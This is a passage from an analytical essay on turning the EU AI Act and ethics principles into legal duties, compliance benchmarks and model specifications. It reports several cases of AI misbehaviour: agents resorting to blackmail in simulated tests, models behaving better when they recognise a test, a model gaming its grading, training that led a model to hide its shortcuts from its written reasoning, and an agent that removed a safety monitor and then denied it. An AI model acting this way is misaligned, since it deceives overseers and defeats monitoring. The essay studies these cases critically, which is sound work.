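| Ban on direct discrimination in hiring | Employer | "Do not lower a score because of ethnic origin" |
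| Law on fraud and deception | Everyone | "Do not win an agreement with a false statement" |

The last row matters because the AI Act's ban probably does not cover the recruitment chatbot that lies about an offer's deadline, but a chatbot trained to follow the ordinary law on deception would have a reason not to lie. For a model trained to obey the law, gaps in the rules on conduct matter more than gaps in Articles 9 to 15. For example, the lack of protection for social background in the EU's employment directives would affect how the model ranks applicants, but the lack of a duty to consult applicants under Article 10 would not.

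Conduct rules are harder to apply to AI models than they appear in the table. Fraud usually requires intent, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that such human concepts may not suit AI systems. Indirect discrimination depends on whether an employer can justify a disadvantage, which a court may decide years later. Legislators have nevertheless begun to describe AI risks in terms of conduct. California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models refer to a model doing things that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them, although both laws impose duties on developers.

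The AI Act's Code of Practice similarly includes "lawlessness" among the tendencies developers should consider when assessing a model. But Kolt and colleagues find that prominent EU and US rules do not require developers to test, before and after release, whether their systems obey the law in general.

### Law-following agents

Cullen O'Keefe, one of the survey's contributors, developed a more demanding version with other colleagues in *Law-Following AI* (2025). Hernandez Delgado (2025) explains in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that they want developers to build agents that refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would serve the person giving the orders. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that do whatever their owner wants, which could have a large market. Agency law relies on human employees and brokers having their own duty to obey the law.

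O'Keefe and colleagues would extend such duties to advanced agents by making them "legal actors", with obligations but no corresponding rights, without making them legal persons. They would combine liability after an illegal act with checks beforehand, especially for agents that governments use, because a court may act too late. Hernandez Delgado shows that similar legal arrangements already exist. Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts are not legal persons, yet each has its own tax identity and segregated assets, and answers to a regulator that must approve it before it operates. An authority could fine an AI agent's asset pool in a similar way.

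She is much less convinced that teaching an agent the law is easier than teaching it human values. An agent that follows only the letter of a rule will look for the nearest action the wording does not forbid. To follow the spirit, it has to work out what the rule is for, which she thinks brings back the problem of values that the law was supposed to avoid.

The first half of this objection is right, but the second half goes too far, because what a rule is for is a narrower question than what is good. A judge can work out that a law on misleading advertising protects buyers from false beliefs without having a complete theory of honesty or agreeing with the law. EU legislators also state their purposes in the recitals. A model that followed only the articles of the AI Act would lose everything the legislators put in Recital 27, while one that followed their purpose would recover some of the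 Guidelines, though with fairness limited to bias that is already illegal. Where the articles and the recitals are both vague, Hernandez Delgado's point holds. The Act's stated purposes don't settle whether to equalise error rates or selection rates, so a model asked to take "appropriate" measures would have to make a judgement about fairness that the legislators avoided.

Her other objection, "performative compliance", is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, a problem already discussed in connection with Article 55. She cites experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which models did so, and in which agents resorted to blackmail in simulated settings, sometimes despite explicit prohibitions. This evidence supports monitoring agents after release, as she recommends, but the objection applies equally to company-written values.

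### Tests based on the AI Act

Developers cannot train or check a model against "appropriate traceability". They need questions whose answers they can score, and something can get lost at each step from the Guidelines to those questions.

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, was the first broad attempt to translate the EU AI Act into tests for large language models. It groups the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models under the principles in Recital 27, translates them into technical requirements, and selects existing benchmarks (sets of test questions and tasks) for each. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) counts about 27 benchmarks in the framework.

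Guldimann and colleagues ran the suite on 12 well-known models, and none met all the requirements. Smaller models generally scored poorly on robustness and safety, and almost all the models did poorly on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. The team blamed the developers' focus on capabilities, but it also criticized the benchmarks, which were thorough for capabilities but often too simple and brittle to support conclusions about privacy and some other subjects.

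Guldimann and colleagues left accountability out of the suite because Recital 27 names it without defining it. They worked with the other six principles but, according to the 2024 review of benchmarks, listed no technical requirement for human agency. That second omission is understandable, because whether a recruiter can override a ranking depends on the software and the workplace in which the model is used. But a developer that used the total score as its measure of trustworthy AI would be aiming for a version of the Guidelines that lacks redress and human oversight. The team states that its results have no legal force, so "non-compliant" here means a low score, not a breach of the law.

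In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the Code of Practice popular benchmarks already cover. They reviewed the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies use, excluded tests of pure coding and mathematics, and added one newer test, Humanity's Last Exam. This gave them six benchmarks with 194,955 questions, including 115,700 from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A language model then judged which of the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code each question tests. To check the method, human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions.

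On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. Everything else in the Code, from cyberattacks to discrimination, accounted for the remaining 7%. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication, or carrying out AI research without people, three abilities central to loss of control.

The zero is weak evidence of what developers test in private, because Prandi and colleagues studied exam-style public benchmarks and left out the SecureBio tests that OpenAI and Anthropic both cited. Exam questions are also a poor way to find out whether an agent will disable its monitoring, because the agent needs an environment where it could try. By October 2026 at least one company was publishing work of this kind. The loss of control chapter in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026)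 runs to about thirty pages or more and includes threat models, capability assessments and a review of specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of a task but not its intent. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

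Private tests make it hard for outsiders to compare one company's results with another's, but questions from public tests can end up in the training data. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI confirmed it had trained GPT-4 on data from two mathematics benchmarks. A published compliance test would carry the same risk.

### When a test becomes the goal

Because a requirement such as fairness is abstract, developers measure it through a metric that captures one aspect of it. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) defines specification overfitting as a system improving on the metric at the expense of the requirement behind it, other metrics, or the task itself.

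In the earlier example, the ranking tool picks 45 of 100 applicants from group A and 24 of 100 from group B, and 16 of those 24 are qualified. If the company trains the tool until B's selection rate reaches 80% of A's, the tool has to pick 36 people from B. Only four of the 76 applicants it had passed over in B are qualified, and the metric counts them all the same. If the tool adds 12 of the 76 at random, about 11 of them will be unqualified. B's selection rate rises from 53% to 80% of A's, but the share of qualified people among the tool's picks from B falls from 67% to about 46%. A recruiter who notices may start to ignore the tool's suggestions from group B, and the group could end up with fewer interviews than before.

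Roth and colleagues argue that the AI Act encourages this by assuming that every requirement has a metric that measures it accurately, and that changing a system to meet the metric harms nothing else. The Act gives no guidance on how to improve a system that fails. Their reading is too strong for some requirements, such as logging and quality management, which need no metric. The danger would grow if harmonised standards set thresholds, because companies that met them would be presumed to comply and so would have a good reason to aim at the number.

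Research offers developers little help. Roth and colleagues analysed 74 papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that measured an additional property, such as fairness or robustness. In 62, the researchers also tried to improve that property, and 48 examined how this affected other measurements. But 59 gave no advice on how to use such metrics during development, and only one made a concrete recommendation for improving the system overall.

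### Google's accidental penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is cheating. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The penalty changed the reasoning more than it changed the model's behaviour.

According to Google's report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), vocabulary related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by about 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model kept mentioning shortcuts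 about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The run was small and was not part of any product, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models, but it is a suggestive analogy for legal compliance. The AI Act relies heavily on records that companies write about themselves, such as risk files and technical documentation. If an authority punished a company for admitting in its risk file that its ranking tool might discriminate, but did not punish companies that left their files blank, companies would soon admit less and their tools would be no fairer.

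The analogy fails in several places. Training automatically adjusts a model, over many steps, towards whatever earns a better grade, whereas the people who write a risk file can refuse to leave something out, or report their employer. An authority can also check more than the file by demanding the test data and running its own tests, and it can fine a company for giving misleading information. Most importantly, Google's penalty had the right target but affected something else. In translation loss, the rule itself covers only part of the principle, so a company can keep honest records and still neglect the rest.

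The result bears directly on Article 55. Developers of the most capable models need evidence about loss of control, and the models' written reasoning is one of the best sources they have. A developer that trains a model to write reasoning that looks compliant destroys that evidence, possibly without noticing.

### From detailed rules to five values

While legislators have been turning principles into rules, OpenAI has moved in the other direction. In October 2026 it revised its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says it made the change because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions do not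 address.

A detailed rule encourages the kind of literal obedience that Hernandez Delgado describes, while a model that understood the reason for the rule should do better in a case nobody foresaw. However, values are harder to check than rules. An outsider can count how often a chatbot fails to disclose that it is software, but can hardly measure "care".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions line by line and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The absolute limits are unchanged, as is the order in which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users take priority. OpenAI removed mostly guidance on style, but it also removed a section on loving humanity, which Mowshowitz does not regard as a matter of style. The new version puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" as something users cannot authorise. Under the new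 version, models should also follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions, check with the user when instructions are unclear, and not get around a prohibition by delegating the task. The Model Spec therefore combines a legal minimum with a broader set of values, which is roughly the arrangement that Kolt and colleagues recommend, except that a company wrote it.

OpenAI's five values also omit fairness and accountability, which are in the Guidelines, though both lists include human agency and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency in the Spec means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. When a recruiter asks a model to rank applicants, the recruiter is the user, and the applicants come under "care", which includes attention to people the model's work affects.

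Writing a value into a document also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new ways to teach the values. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Getting from the Spec to the model's behavior is a second translation, and it can lose as much as the one from the Guidelines to the law.

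### When the loss reaches the model

Whether a gap in the law becomes a gap in a model's behaviour depends on what the developer does with the law.

| Use of the law | Does the loss reach the model? |
|---|---|
| The company documents a finished model | No |
| It changes the training data to comply with Article 10 | Yes, in that it corrects only what Article 10 counts as bias |
| It runs a compliance test once, on questions the model has never seen | Hardly |
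| It trains twenty versions and releases the one with the best compliance score | Partly, because choosing by the score favours whatever the score measures |
| It trains directly on the compliance score | Yes, and specification overfitting can add further losses |
| It trains the model to obey conduct rules, within a broader specification | Only where the broader specification has the same gap |
| It trains the model to obey the law and nothing else | Yes, in full |

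The fourth row is the easiest to overlook. A company can truthfully say that it never trained on the test, even though it used the test to choose which model to sell. If several versions of the ranking tool are about equally accurate and the company always keeps the one with the smallest difference in error rates, the company will gradually adopt that idea of fairness without ever deciding to.

The developer of the underlying model and the software company can also be in different rows. The developer may train its model to treat people fairly, under a specification that goes well beyond the law. The software company may then train the same model further on 20,000 old hiring decisions until it passes an error-rate test. This second round of training can override the first, and the applicant from the little-known university would then be ranked by what the recruiters who made those decisions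 preferred.
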